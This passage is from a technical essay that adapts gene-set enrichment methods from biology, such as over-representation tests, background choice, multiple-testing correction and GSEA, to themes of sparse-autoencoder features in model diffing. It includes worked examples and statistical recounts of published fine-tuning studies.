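The settings involve some judgment. *Frequency and duration of sensory flicker control transcriptional profiles in 5xFAD mice* used a power of 6 and modules of at least 50 genes, while *Hippocampal CA3 transcriptional modules associated with granule cell alterations and cognitive impairment* used a power of 12. Both chose the power to make the network roughly "scale-free", meaning that a few genes have very many strong links.

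Modules can include genes that no curator has studied, but they depend on which samples were used to calculate the correlations. Suppose the expression of two genes varies independently among healthy people and among patients, and the disease raises both by two standard deviations. In a pooled sample with equal numbers of patients and healthy people, their correlation is 0.5. The disease created this correlation, so a module built on it can't serve as independent evidence about the disease. Modules from healthy tissue, or from another study, avoid this problem.

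### Grouping features by their labels

The quickest way to group features is to have a language model sort their labels into categories, as Chopra did with seven categories. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a language model reduce the description of each crosscoder feature to one or two words, such as "religion", instead of using a fixed list of categories. They then compared these categories with the exam subjects in which a model had become worse after training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. They rightly finalized the categories before consulting the list of subjects.

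Sorting by label takes little work, and it can produce categories that match the behaviors people care about. But it uses only the words in the label. A feature labeled "apologies" might accompany refusals, customer service or fictional dialogue, and the language model has to guess which. Experience with the Gene Ontology suggests that errors like this are easy to miss. Aleksander and colleagues report that when language models wrote definitions for new terms, some were plausible but subtly incorrect, and only the more expert curators noticed.

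A researcher can also turn each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cluster the embeddings. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) does this for all 36,864 features of a dictionary for SmolLM2, a small open model. Its tool arranges the labels on maps at several levels of detail, so a user can move from a broad group to its parts. The method uses no change scores, so the groups are safe to use in a later test.

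The quality of the labels limits the quality of the groups. Many of the labels that Marcílio-Jr and Eler list for programming and symbols are near-duplicates about arrows, bullets and menu markers. One feature's label combines file extensions with the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". Embeddings also tend to capture topic better than stance, so "gives medical advice" and "declines to give medical advice" may be placed close together even though fine-tuning could move them in opposite directions.

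### Grouping features by co-activation or direction

Co-activation is the closest counterpart of co-expression. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two features are active together with how often they would be if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

If two features are each active on 1 percent of tokens, they would both be active on 0.01 percent by chance. If they are actually active together on 0.2 percent, which is 20 times as often, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 20, or about 4.3. Linking each pair of features that has a high PMI produces a network, which a community-detection algorithm such as Leiden can divide into groups with many links inside them and few between them.

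This method needs no labels, but features can be active together for reasons unrelated to shared meaning. In a large collection of web text, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* found that features for questions and answers co-occurred with features for software, because much of the text came from the programming site Stack Exchange. In a collection of internet comments, features for offensive language co-occurred with features for race, gender and religion. A set that combined these features would be a poor measure of offensiveness.

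Features that could replace each other cause the opposite problem. If a dictionary has separate features for refusing questions about drugs and about weapons, most tokens will activate at most one of them. The two may then seem unrelated or even opposed when we count how often they activate on the same token. Counting over whole conversations helps only if both topics come up in the same conversation.

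*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) groups individual neurons that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions. One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, that together promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". The paper tested its communities by intervening on them in held-out prompts. Many prompts had no community that explained them, but grouping by joint effect is still a better basis for a behavioral theme than grouping by co-occurrence.

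Decoder directions are even easier to compare, since computing their cosines requires no text. This comparison works best for features that are fragments of one concept. If the directions for two dog breeds each consist of a shared "dog" part and a perpendicular, breed-specific part of equal length, their cosine is 0.5. For broader groups, the cosines may carry almost no information. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) compared clusters of features from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Clusters based on the words that occur together near a feature's strong activations scored 0.516 for purity on alphabetic patterns, while clusters based on decoder cosine scored 0.000. The families were heuristic and the test text was synthetic, so this is weak evidence about behavioral themes, but it gives no reason to expect directions alone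 to find them.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Wider dictionaries split features into more specific ones, as the San Francisco example showed. Kassem and Shi's team saw the same in their crosscoders, where a wide dictionary had a feature for "statistical significance" and narrower dictionaries had a broader "Statistics" feature. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, measured this splitting in simulated data with known underlying variables. In dictionaries that keep a fixed number of active features, the number of features per variable grew roughly exponentially with dictionary width. Schuster still chose 10,000 features for a real model whose representations had only 20 numbers, because redundant features seemed better than missing ones.

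Absorption occurs when a general feature is inactive on some of the cases it should cover because a narrower feature activates instead. Suppose the activations for "corgi" are the sum of a "dog" direction and a perpendicular corgi-specific direction, each of length 1. If each direction has its own feature, the sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single corgi feature that points along the sum gives an equally good reconstruction with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favors a corgi feature that already includes the "dog" direction, and the dog feature stays at zero on corgis even though its label will still be "dogs".

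In model diffing, a rise in one feature can therefore cause a fall in another. If fine-tuning pushes the corgi feature just above its threshold, the dog feature may stop firing, and the list of changes will contain one increase and one decrease for a concept that barely changed. A theme that includes both features will look incoherent because they changed in opposite directions.

Splitting has a more serious effect on set size. Take a hypothetical refusal theme that has three features in a small dictionary: one for declining a request, one for apologizing and one for legal warnings. In a large dictionary, these split into 30, 8 and 2 features, 40 in total. Suppose 5 percent of all features change in any comparison, and fine-tuning changes one of the three concepts completely.

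| | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the theme | 3 | 40 |
| Changed if only apologizing changes | 1 (33 percent) | 8 (20 percent) |
| Probability of at least that many by chance | 0.14 | 0.0007 |
| Changed if only declining changes | 1 (33 percent) | 30 (75 percent) |
| Probability of at least that many by chance | 0.14 | practically 0 |

The same change in the model looks unremarkable in one dictionary and very strong in the other. But the eight apology features are fragments of one concept and change together, so they are not eight separate pieces of evidence.

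Splitting can also hide a change. If a feature splits into ten equally common fragments, each is active on a tenth of the original feature's prompts, and its *t* score is lower than the original's by a factor of about √10. A score of 5 becomes 1.6, which is below most cutoffs. So a wider dictionary can make a theme look stronger or weaker, depending on how many fragments still pass the cutoff.

One remedy is to count concepts instead of features. The researcher merges fragments that have similar directions and related labels, then counts each merged group once. In the example, both dictionaries would then have one changed concept out of three. Another remedy is to repeat the analysis at two dictionary widths and keep the themes that appear in both. Either way, the researcher has to choose the rule before seeing the scores.

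### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

If concepts form a hierarchy, a dictionary could represent it directly. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives each general feature its own small dictionary of sub-features, which can be active only when the general feature is. In one example from Gemma 2 2B, a general feature for marriage has sub-features for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. The sub-features of each general feature then form a set without a separate grouping step.

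In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six types of dictionary for this purpose on image models. For most types, they had to construct the hierarchy after training, based on how often one feature is active when another is. They used 500,000 images to build it and another 500,000 to evaluate it. The hierarchy included about a third of the features in an ordinary dictionary, and the groups were semantically reasonable. Some groups were odd, though. In a dictionary trained at several levels of sparsity at once, one group included angels with birds, and another combined swimming pools with billiards under "pool".

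Muchane's design did poorly on this test. Its sub-features were usually no more specific than their parents, so the hierarchy had little meaning. It also produced 361 groups of exactly 16 sub-features, but that number was fixed in advance, so it isn't evidence about the model. These results come from images, and the design may do better on text, though a fixed group size would be uninformative there too.

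Grandien and colleagues also found a soft form of absorption, in which a general feature and a specific one were both active, but the general one tended to be weaker when the specific one was stronger. The dictionaries that reduced ordinary absorption were still prone to this.

*TaxoSAE* (2026) starts with an existing taxonomy and trains features to follow it. This approach comes closest to a curated catalog, and because the taxonomy comes first, the results can't have influenced it. So far, the taxonomies have three levels and at most 18 end points, far too few to cover everything that fine-tuning might change.

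### Sets from contrasting prompts

A researcher who already has a behavior in mind can define a set by running a model on two groups of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and keeping the features whose activations differ most between them. MSigDB's sets of genes that respond to a chemical come from similar experiments. Because the feature set is based on measured activations, its connection to the behavior doesn't depend on the wording of labels.

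The contrast may also pick up other differences between the prompts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* had a model answer the same questions in different tones and looked for features that distinguished the answers. For a casual tone, the top feature was slang and informal speech, as expected. For an organized tone, it was "Q/A transition points in educational content", which is related to organization but would also change after any fine-tuning on school material.

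The model used to select the features also matters. In Galichin and colleagues' comparison, features chosen in the chat model controlled refusal better, but fine-tuning had influenced which ones were selected. Such a list can show which features carry refusal in the chat model, but it isn't a neutral set for testing whether refusal features changed. A set for that test should come from the base model or a different fine-tuned model. Contrasts are also limited to the behaviors that someone thought to contrast.

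### When the changed features define the categories

Most published pipelines, including those of *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* and *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, select the changed features first and group them afterward. This is a sensible way to generate hypotheses, but it is circular to then test whether those groups contain unusually many changed features.

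Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features and a harmless fine-tuning shifts them at random. A researcher takes the 200 features that changed most, and a language model sorts them into ten themes of 20. All 20 features in each theme are among those 200, whereas a random set of 20 would include 0.4 of them on average. All ten themes would therefore pass an enrichment test, and so would ten themes made the same way if any other 200 features had changed most.

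A subtler version derives the categories from the changed features alone, then sorts the whole dictionary into them. Suppose three of the 200 changed features concern late deliveries, so the language model proposes the category "apologies for late delivery". Five features in the dictionary fit it. The probability that three or more of five given features changed by chance is about 0.00008. But 10,000 features can be divided into 2,000 separate groups of five, and the chance that at least one group has three or more changed members is about 14 percent. Groups can also overlap, so there are many more possible categories. The researcher tests this one category only because the language model proposed it from features already known to have changed.

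In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play the strategy game Diplomacy and selected features whose activity correlated with the training step. A language model then discarded the uninteresting features and grouped the rest. Three experts rated the grouped features as more helpful than single features (0.85 against 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1).

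Yan and colleagues validated the groups by checking whether a description of each one helped a language model tell early samples of play from late ones. The descriptions helped significantly for 26 of 29 groups, compared with 9 of 20 single features. This check is more informative than an enrichment test would have been, provided that the samples played no part in selecting the features. Some of the groups' advantage over single features may come from discarding uninteresting features.

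The safest remedy is to group the entire dictionary before computing any change scores. The prompt for the language model that sorts the labels should not reveal which features changed or what the fine-tuning was for. Co-activation should be measured in the base model on separate text, for the same reason that gene modules should not be derived from a pooled sample of patients and healthy people. The finished sets should have a version number, as releases of the Gene Ontology do.

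Sometimes the changed features suggest a category that nobody had anticipated. Comparing the same two models on new prompts isn't enough to confirm it, because mostly the same features will change again and the same theme will reappear. A second fine-tuning run is a better test. If only one run is available, the researcher can define the categories from a random half of the features, then have the other half sorted into them blind and test only that half. Features that are fragments of one concept should stay in the same half, or the second half will partly repeat the first.

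### Models for which a catalog exists

Features from models of gene expression can be grouped using biologists' existing gene sets. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained dictionaries on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, two models each trained on gene expression from about 30 million cells. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and tested whether they overlapped more than expected by chance with sets from the Gene Ontology, KEGG, Reactome and two databases of gene and protein interactions. One feature, whose top genes included *CDK1* and *CDC20*, matched the cell cycle.

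Of Geneformer's 82,525 live features (those active at least once on a held-out sample), 52.4 percent had at least one significant annotation, compared with 31.0 percent of scGPT's 24,527. Annotated Geneformer features had about eight annotations each on average. These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, because genes in the same pathway tend to be active together, and almost any method that picks out 20 co-expressed genes will often match something in a large catalog. Labels for language features have a similar problem. Yan and colleagues cite work in which randomized baselines earned similar scores for automated interpretability.

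Kendiukhov also grouped the features by co-activation, using PMI and the Leiden algorithm. Each Geneformer layer had 6 to 12 modules, which covered at least 96 percent of its live features. With about 4,600 features in a layer, a typical module has several hundred members, too many to represent a specific theme. More than 95 percent of the features without annotations shared a module with annotated ones, but Kendiukhov notes that this is almost unavoidable with so few modules. Decoder directions did not help identify the modules, since they were hardly more similar for features in the same module than for features in different ones.

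Kendiukhov used the catalog to test what the annotations meant by removing 50 annotated features from Geneformer, one at a time. The median removal disturbed predictions for genes that matched the feature's annotation 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, perhaps because the experiment used placeholder expression values. A harder test used cells in which experimenters had suppressed one of 48 genes that regulate others. The Geneformer features that responded matched the suppressed gene's known targets for only three of the 48. An annotation can therefore correctly describe what a feature's genes have in common even when the model has learned little about how they regulate each other.

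Researchers could annotate language model features in much the same way, using a feature's top 20 passages instead of its top 20 genes. They would test these passages against labels that people have already assigned, such as the type of harm in a request or the subject of an exam question. Others could then check the evidence for placing a feature in a set. Judging by Geneformer, many features would match no label, and the researchers would have to decide whether to keep them in the background.

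## Counting changed features in each set

With the feature sets fixed in advance, a researcher can count the changed features in each set and work out whether there are more than chance would explain. Biologists call this over-representation analysis. *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* (Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora, 2024) dates the method to 1999 and reports that seven of the eight most popular tools for gene set analysis still use it. It is popular largely because a user can paste a list of genes into a website and get results almost at once. The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends heavily on earlier decisions about which features count as changed and which form the background.

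### The test step by step

Take an invented comparison that uses a dictionary of 16,384 features. One feature set, "caution", has 120 features for risks, warnings and refusals. The researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a cutoff for the change score and list the features that pass it. Suppose 400 do.
2. Choose the background, meaning all the features that could have made the list. For now, this is the whole dictionary.
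3. Count the changed features inside and outside the set. Suppose nine of the 120 caution features changed.
4. Calculate the probability of a count at least that high if membership in the set had no connection with change.

| | Changed | Not changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the caution set | 9 | 111 | 120 |
| Outside it | 391 | 15,873 | 16,264 |
| Total | 400 | 15,984 | 16,384 |

The set would contain about 2.9 changed features by chance (120 × 400 / 16,384). It contains nine, so its fold enrichment (observed count divided by expected count) is 3.1.

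For the probability, let *N* be the size of the background, *K* the number of changed features, *n* the size of the set and *k* the number of changed features in it. If every choice of *K* features out of *N* is equally likely, the number in the set follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X=j) = \frac{\binom{n}{j}\binom{N-n}{K-j}}{\binom{N}{K}}, \qquad p = \sum_{j=k}^{\min(n,K)} P(X=j)$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick the changed features, and the numerator is the number of those ways that put exactly *j* of them in the set. This calculation is the one-sided form of Fisher's exact test. For the caution set, *p* is 0.0027.

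The formula treats features as if they changed independently. This is wrong for features that tend to fire together, so the true p-value is usually larger than the calculated one.

A p-value also depends on both the strength of an enrichment and the size of the set. Suppose 10 percent of a background of 4,000 features changed. A set with 4 changed features out of 20 and a set with 80 out of 400 both have a fold enrichment of 2, but the first has a p-value of 0.13 and the second has a p-value below 0.000001. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* (Mubeen, Kodamullil and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 comparisons of methods and noted that over-representation tests tend to give larger sets lower p-values. Sorting themes by p-value therefore tends to move broad themes such as "formatting" to the top. *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (Bora,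 McKenzie and Ziemann, 2026) recommends removing the sets that fail the significance cutoff and sorting the rest by enrichment.

### Correcting for the number of sets

Testing 50 feature sets instead of thousands of features eases the multiple testing problem, but chance alone will still produce two or three p-values below 0.05 on average. The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts the one at rank *r*:

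$$p^{\text{adj}}_{(r)} = \min_{s \ge r} \; \frac{m}{s}\, p_{(s)}$$

Suppose the three smallest p-values among 50 sets are 0.0004, 0.0027 (the caution set) and 0.02, and the others are unremarkable. Their adjusted values are 0.02, 0.07 and 0.33. The caution set now misses a 5 percent cutoff, although its unadjusted p-value looked convincing.

Bora and colleagues measured how much this correction matters by drawing 100 random lists of 1,000 genes and testing each against the Reactome pathways. On average, 10.4 pathways per list had a p-value below 0.01 before correction, and 0.02 did afterward.

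The multiplier *m* must include every set the researcher tested. Ziemann and colleagues found that some tools discard any set with no changed members before they apply the correction. If 20 of the 50 feature sets contain no changed features, such a tool corrects for 30 tests instead of 50, even though the researcher tested those 20 sets too. In simulated data, fixing this error raised precision (the share of reported sets that had really changed) by 11.7 percent and lowered recall (the share of really changed sets that the tool reported) by 16.6 percent. The error matters most when the list has fewer than 500 genes and the sets are small, as will often be the case in model diffing.

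### Choosing the background

The p-value of 0.003 depends on a background that may include thousands of features that could not have made the list. Suppose only 4,000 of the 16,384 features fired on the researcher's prompts in either model. The other 12,384 never fired, so their change scores were zero. Suppose also that all 120 caution features were among the 4,000, which is plausible if many of the prompts concerned dangerous subjects.

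| | Whole dictionary | Features that fired |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the background | 16,384 | 4,000 |
| Share that changed | 2.4 percent | 10 percent |
| Expected changes in the caution set | 2.9 | 12 |
| Observed changes | 9 | 9 |
| Fold enrichment | 3.1 | 0.75 |
| p-value | 0.003 | 0.86 |

The caution set is no longer enriched, because its features changed slightly less often than the average feature that fired. The first test showed enrichment because all of the caution features fired, compared with 24 percent of the dictionary, and that difference comes from the prompts rather than the fine-tuning. A set of 120 features with 12 changes, exactly the average rate for features that fired, would still have a p-value of about 0.00004 against the whole dictionary.

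Using the right background doesn't always weaken a result. If only 30 of the caution features had fired, the other 90 would drop out of the set as well as the background. The expected count would then be 3, and nine changed features would give a p-value of about 0.002. So the nine changed features could be good evidence or no evidence, depending on how many features in the set had a chance to change.

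Biologists made the same mistake for years. *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data* (Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher, 2015) describes three reasons why a list of changed genes may favor some functions from the start. The instrument may cover some functions better than others, it may detect some genes more reliably, and each tissue expresses its own selection of genes. A dictionary's coverage of topics, its activation thresholds and the choice of prompts can bias a list of features in similar ways.

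One of their examples is a study of muscle before and after bed rest, which ran about 40,000 uncorrected tests and then found enrichment for energy and protein metabolism, both of which are prominent in muscle anyway. Another is a study of liver from obese patients, in which 657 genes showed enrichment for processes that would be expected of almost any list of liver genes. Both results were persuasive because they looked biologically sensible. Timmons and colleagues did not reanalyze either study, so they showed that the evidence was weak but not that the conclusions were false. They do report from their own work that using a proper background tends to reduce or remove the significance of enriched terms. Given the size of these biases, they also considered p-values of 0.001 or even 0.0001 too marginal to support an interpretation.

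Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, then checked how common the problem was. They examined 186 open-access articles from 2019, which contained 235 enrichment analyses:

| What they looked for | Analyses |
|---|---|
| Over-representation tests that described an appropriate background | 8 of 197 (4 percent) |
| Analyses with a statistical test that described a correction for multiple testing | 119 of 221 (54 percent) |
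| Analyses with none of the major problems they looked for | 35 of 235 (15 percent) |

These figures describe what the articles reported, so some researchers may have used a proper background without mentioning it. Wijesooriya and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell how many of the articles' conclusions were wrong. The sample may overrepresent lower-ranked journals, but in a larger sample of 1,630 analyses, the team found almost no relationship between the quality of an analysis and the journal's rank or the article's citations.

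They also measured the effect of the wrong background on seven data sets, in which only about 38 percent of the annotated genes were detectable. Using all annotated genes as the background produced lists of significant pathways that overlapped with the correct lists by only 44 percent on average (pathways in both lists divided by pathways in either). In another example, Bora and colleagues found 207 significant pathways with the correct background, and the wrong one added 601 false positives. The distortion could easily be greater for language models, because a set of prompts may activate an even smaller share of the features in a large dictionary.

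A background can be too small. *Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research* tested the same 729 changed genes against four backgrounds: an entire public database and three lists of genes detected in muscle, with 9,389, 12,190 and 18,605 genes. The results were least significant on average with the background that best matched the genes that could have been among the 729, and the other three backgrounds produced false categories. In model diffing, a background built only from features that fired in the base model would be too small, because it would leave out features that began to fire after fine-tuning.

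The right background therefore depends on the change score. If the score compares activations, a feature can change only if it fires. If the score is the cosine with the average difference, which doesn't require a feature to fire, the whole dictionary is a reasonable background.

For the *t* score, it is even possible to calculate how often a feature has to fire. Suppose a feature's activation changes on only *m* of *n* prompts. Its *t* score is highest when all *m* changes are equal, and in that case it is approximately

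$$t_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{1-m/n}}$$

which is close to √*m* when *m* is much smaller than *n*. With a cutoff of 3 and 1,000 prompts, a feature that fires on fewer than nine prompts in the two models together can't pass, however strongly it changes. Such features should be left out of the background. Biologists use similar rules of thumb, such as an average of at least ten sequencing reads per sample.

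Features without a usable label belong in the background if they could have changed, even though they are in no set. Some gene analysis tools silently remove genes without annotations. When Ziemann and colleagues put these genes back, they found between 31 and 94 percent more significant gene sets in most of their seven data sets. The error was worse with small catalogs, and feature catalogs are usually small. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 active features have no label and only 20 of those changed. Removing them raises the share of changed features in the background from 10 percent to 12.7 percent, so every set needs a larger share of changed features to count as enriched.

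### Where to draw the cutoff

An over-representation test considers only whether each feature's change score passes a cutoff. With a cutoff of 3, a feature with a *t* score of 2.99 is not counted as changed, while features with scores of 3.01 and 30 count equally. *Ten Years of Pathway Analysis* (Khatri, Sirota and Butte, 2012) makes the same criticism of gene analysis, where a gene with a p-value of 0.051 can be left off the list.

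The cutoff can also change the conclusion. Return to the caution set and the background of 4,000 features, and suppose that most of the set's changed features changed a lot:

| Features counted as changed | Expected in the caution set | Observed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 100 | 3 | 7 | 0.03 |
| The top 200 | 6 | 8 | 0.25 |
| The top 400 | 12 | 9 | 0.86 |

All three rows describe the same data. The strict cutoff detects a few large changes, and the loose one would be better at detecting many moderate changes. Either can be a sensible choice, but a researcher who tries all three cutoffs and reports only the first is more likely to report a finding that is due to chance.

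Wünsch, Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *To Tweak or Not to Tweak*, studied this kind of selection by imitating a researcher who keeps adjusting an analysis to get either as many significant gene sets as possible or a better result for one favorite set. They ran this process in 638 settings, using seven methods and two real data sets. In most settings, they randomly shuffled the sample labels, so any significant result had to be false. They found that the potential for inflated results was particularly high for a group of methods that are popular despite frequent criticism.

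Bora and colleagues found that a list of 700 to 900 genes, or 5 to 9 percent of those detected, worked best in their example. The same percentages of 4,000 active features would be 200 to 360 features. These numbers come from one gene expression data set, so it would be unwise to rely on them. It is more important to choose the list length before looking at the themes, and to report the results at half and double that length.

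The researcher also has to decide whether to combine increases and decreases in one list. Bora and colleagues found 82 percent fewer significant pathways when they tested both directions together, because genes in a pathway mostly rise or fall together. Features in a set may be less consistent, since feature splitting can make related features move in opposite directions. Testing the increases, the decreases and the combined list is reasonable if the correction for multiple testing counts all three tests.

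A good way to check all of these choices is to run the procedure on lists that should produce no significant results. *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis* examines a standard method for studying microRNAs, short molecules that suppress genes, in which analysts predict which genes the microRNAs target and then test those genes for over-representation. The paper found that this method produces significant results even for microRNAs chosen at random, and it identified 40 published studies that had used it. For model features, a researcher can draw random lists from the background or, better, use the features that changed in a control fine-tune.

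### Recounting the themes of a preference-tuned Gemma

Published tables of themes often contain percentages without a statistical test. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain why users prefer one version of Gemma 2 9B to Google's instruction-tuned version. The more popular version had additional training with SimPO, a method that makes preferred answers more probable. It scored 20 points higher on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, or 15 points higher after an adjustment for style. They suspected that some of the improvement was superficial and hoped that the models' features would show what had changed.

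They first trained a crosscoder on the two versions and found no features exclusive to either. They then compared each version with the original pretrained model, using crosscoders with 114,688 features and the latent scaling check. This gave 113 features specific to the instruction-tuned version and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus described the features and sorted them into 30 categories within seven broader classes. The paper's main results are differences in each category's share of features, such as a 151.7 percent increase for instruction following.

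The paper gives these shares as percentages, so the counts below are inferred. All the shares match whole numbers out of 112 features for the instruction-tuned version and 89 for the SimPO version. These totals are slightly lower than the reported 113 and 92, perhaps because a few features never received a category. The p-values come from two-sided Fisher tests on the inferred counts.

| Category or class | Instruction-tuned (of 112) | SimPO (of 89) | Reported change | p-value |
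|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% | 0.41 |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% | 0.59 |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% | 0.36 |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% | 0.39 |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% | 0.39 |

The 151.7 percent increase reflects a rise from two features to four. With two features in the instruction-tuned version, the SimPO version would have needed eight for a p-value below 0.05. The increase in the share of safety features comes from one additional feature and a smaller total. Even if both versions had 18 safety features, the same calculation would give an increase of 26 percent, because 18 out of 89 is a larger share than 18 out of 112.

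A chi-square test across all seven classes, using the reconstructed counts, gives a p-value of about 0.90, so random sorting would usually produce larger differences than these. The paper also reports a 17.4 percent decrease in technical capabilities such as code and math, but that figure is for a class that also includes business emails, creative writing and role-play. The code category itself went from seven features to four.

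SimPO may still have changed these behaviors, since a real doubling could easily go undetected in counts this small. Boughorbel and colleagues caution that their findings may not generalize to other models and that they can't establish whether the feature differences cause the performance differences. But the paper also describes the themes as explanations for the model's scores, and the counts are too small to support that.

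The direct comparison of the two versions is more convincing. It found no exclusive features, which suggests that SimPO mostly adjusted what the instruction-tuned model already had. Boughorbel and colleagues interpret it the same way. A graded score from a frozen dictionary might have found more differences. The roughly 200 features specific to the tuned versions are useful candidates for further study, and the proposed losses in hallucination detection and self-reference are hypotheses that researchers could test on the models' answers.

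### Recounting Chopra's flipped features

Chopra also looked for the features that fine-tuning had disturbed in the four copies of Gemma 3 1B. For each copy, Chopra took the differences in activation from the base model and found the directions along which they varied most (their principal directions). Chopra then pushed the base model's activations a typical distance along each direction and recorded which features "flipped", or switched on or off. A direction was an outlier if it flipped unusually many features compared with the other directions in the same layer. If there were no outliers, Chopra used the five directions with the most flips.

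One of the paper's main findings is that safety training affects early layers more than other training does. Safety training produced 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, a ratio of 3. The ratio was 0.5 for arithmetic, 1 for logical inference and 0.2 for tool calling, in which a model learns to write requests to other software.

These totals are all multiples of ten because Chopra kept the ten features that flipped most often for each selected direction. So the ratio of 3 means the method selected three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. It doesn't measure how many features flipped in total. The number of outliers isn't a good substitute, since it depends on how unevenly the flips are spread across directions. At layer 7, one direction accounted for 89 percent of the variance in the safety-trained model's differences, leaving at most 11 percent for the other two.

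Chopra's other measurements show the opposite. In the largest dictionary, the cosine similarity between feature activations before and after safety training was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, so the later layer changed more, as it did for the other three tasks.

The theme shares have a different problem. Code features made up 5 of the 20 selected features for arithmetic at layer 22 and 4 of the 10 for logical inference. Neither task involves programming, so Chopra suggests that code features serve as general scaffolding that fine-tuning reuses. Whether these shares are surprising depends on how common code features are among all the features that could have flipped, and the paper doesn't report this base rate:

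| If code features make up | Chance of at least 5 in 20 | Chance of at least 4 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of the background | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 20 percent of the background | 0.37 | 0.12 |

The base rate matters even more for the "collateral" category. It accounted for 5 of the 10 selected features for arithmetic at layer 7, which Chopra takes as a sign that fine-tuning is imprecise. But the language model that sorted the features had instructions to use "collateral" by default for anything unrelated to an assistant's abilities. A large dictionary contains many features for particular people, places and subjects, so half may be no higher than the category's share of the whole dictionary. Bora and colleagues include this problem in their list of ten mistakes, since a count or proportion of selected genes is misleading without their frequency in the background.

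The collateral share also depends on the dictionary, even for the same fine-tuned model. For tool calling at layer 22, it was 17 of 40 features (42.5 percent) in the dictionary with 16,384 features, 13 of 50 (26 percent) in the one with 65,536 and 6 of 50 (12 percent) in the one with 262,144. A Fisher test comparing the smallest dictionary with the largest gives a p-value of about 0.001, much lower than for any of the differences between the two Gemma versions above. The share doesn't always fall, though. For arithmetic at layer 7, it rose from 30 to 50 percent.

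Chopra reports this dependence and suggests that wider dictionaries separate unrelated concepts better. The main results use the widest dictionary. At layer 22, it usually gives the lowest collateral share, which makes the claim about unrelated features harder to support. Chopra also notes that the study covers only one small model and one family of dictionaries, and that the quality of the dictionaries limits the analysis.

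The findings that don't rely on counting selected features are more reliable. One is the gap between raw and feature similarity. Another is that the differences in activation were more concentrated at layer 7, where one direction explained 68 to 89 percent of the variance, than at layer 22, where the leading direction explained 17 to 33 percent. Chopra has published the code, so someone could still make the theme shares informative by taking a random sample of the features that could have flipped, having the same language model sort them into the same seven categories, and comparing the shares.

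## Using the full ranking of features

*Pathway Analysis of Expression Data* (Emmert-Streib and Glazko, 2011) points out that the power of an over-representation test depends entirely on the list chosen beforehand. Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA) instead keeps every feature, ranks them all by change score, and tests whether the members of a set gather near one end of the ranking.

### The diabetes study

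Mootha, Lindgren and colleagues (2003) introduced GSEA in *PGC-1alpha-responsive genes involved in oxidative phosphorylation are coordinately downregulated in human diabetes*. They measured gene expression in thigh muscle from 43 men, 17 with normal glucose tolerance, 8 with impaired tolerance and 18 with type 2 diabetes. None of the roughly 11,000 genes with measurable expression differed significantly between the groups after correction for multiple testing.

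They then tested 149 gene sets, chosen without looking at the results. The highest-scoring set contained 106 genes for oxidative phosphorylation. Expression of these genes was typically only 20 percent lower in men with diabetes, but it was lower for 94 of the 106. Mootha and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses among the men 1,000 times and recorded the best score among all 149 sets each time. The best shuffled score beat the real one in 29 shuffles, which gives a p-value of 0.029 that already accounts for testing 149 sets.

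Two years later, Subramanian and colleagues revised the method and compared it with a count of changed genes. GSEA gave the oxidative phosphorylation set a p-value of 0.008 and a false discovery rate of 4 percent. The count gave 0.08 and 50 percent, so a researcher who relied on the count would have missed the set.

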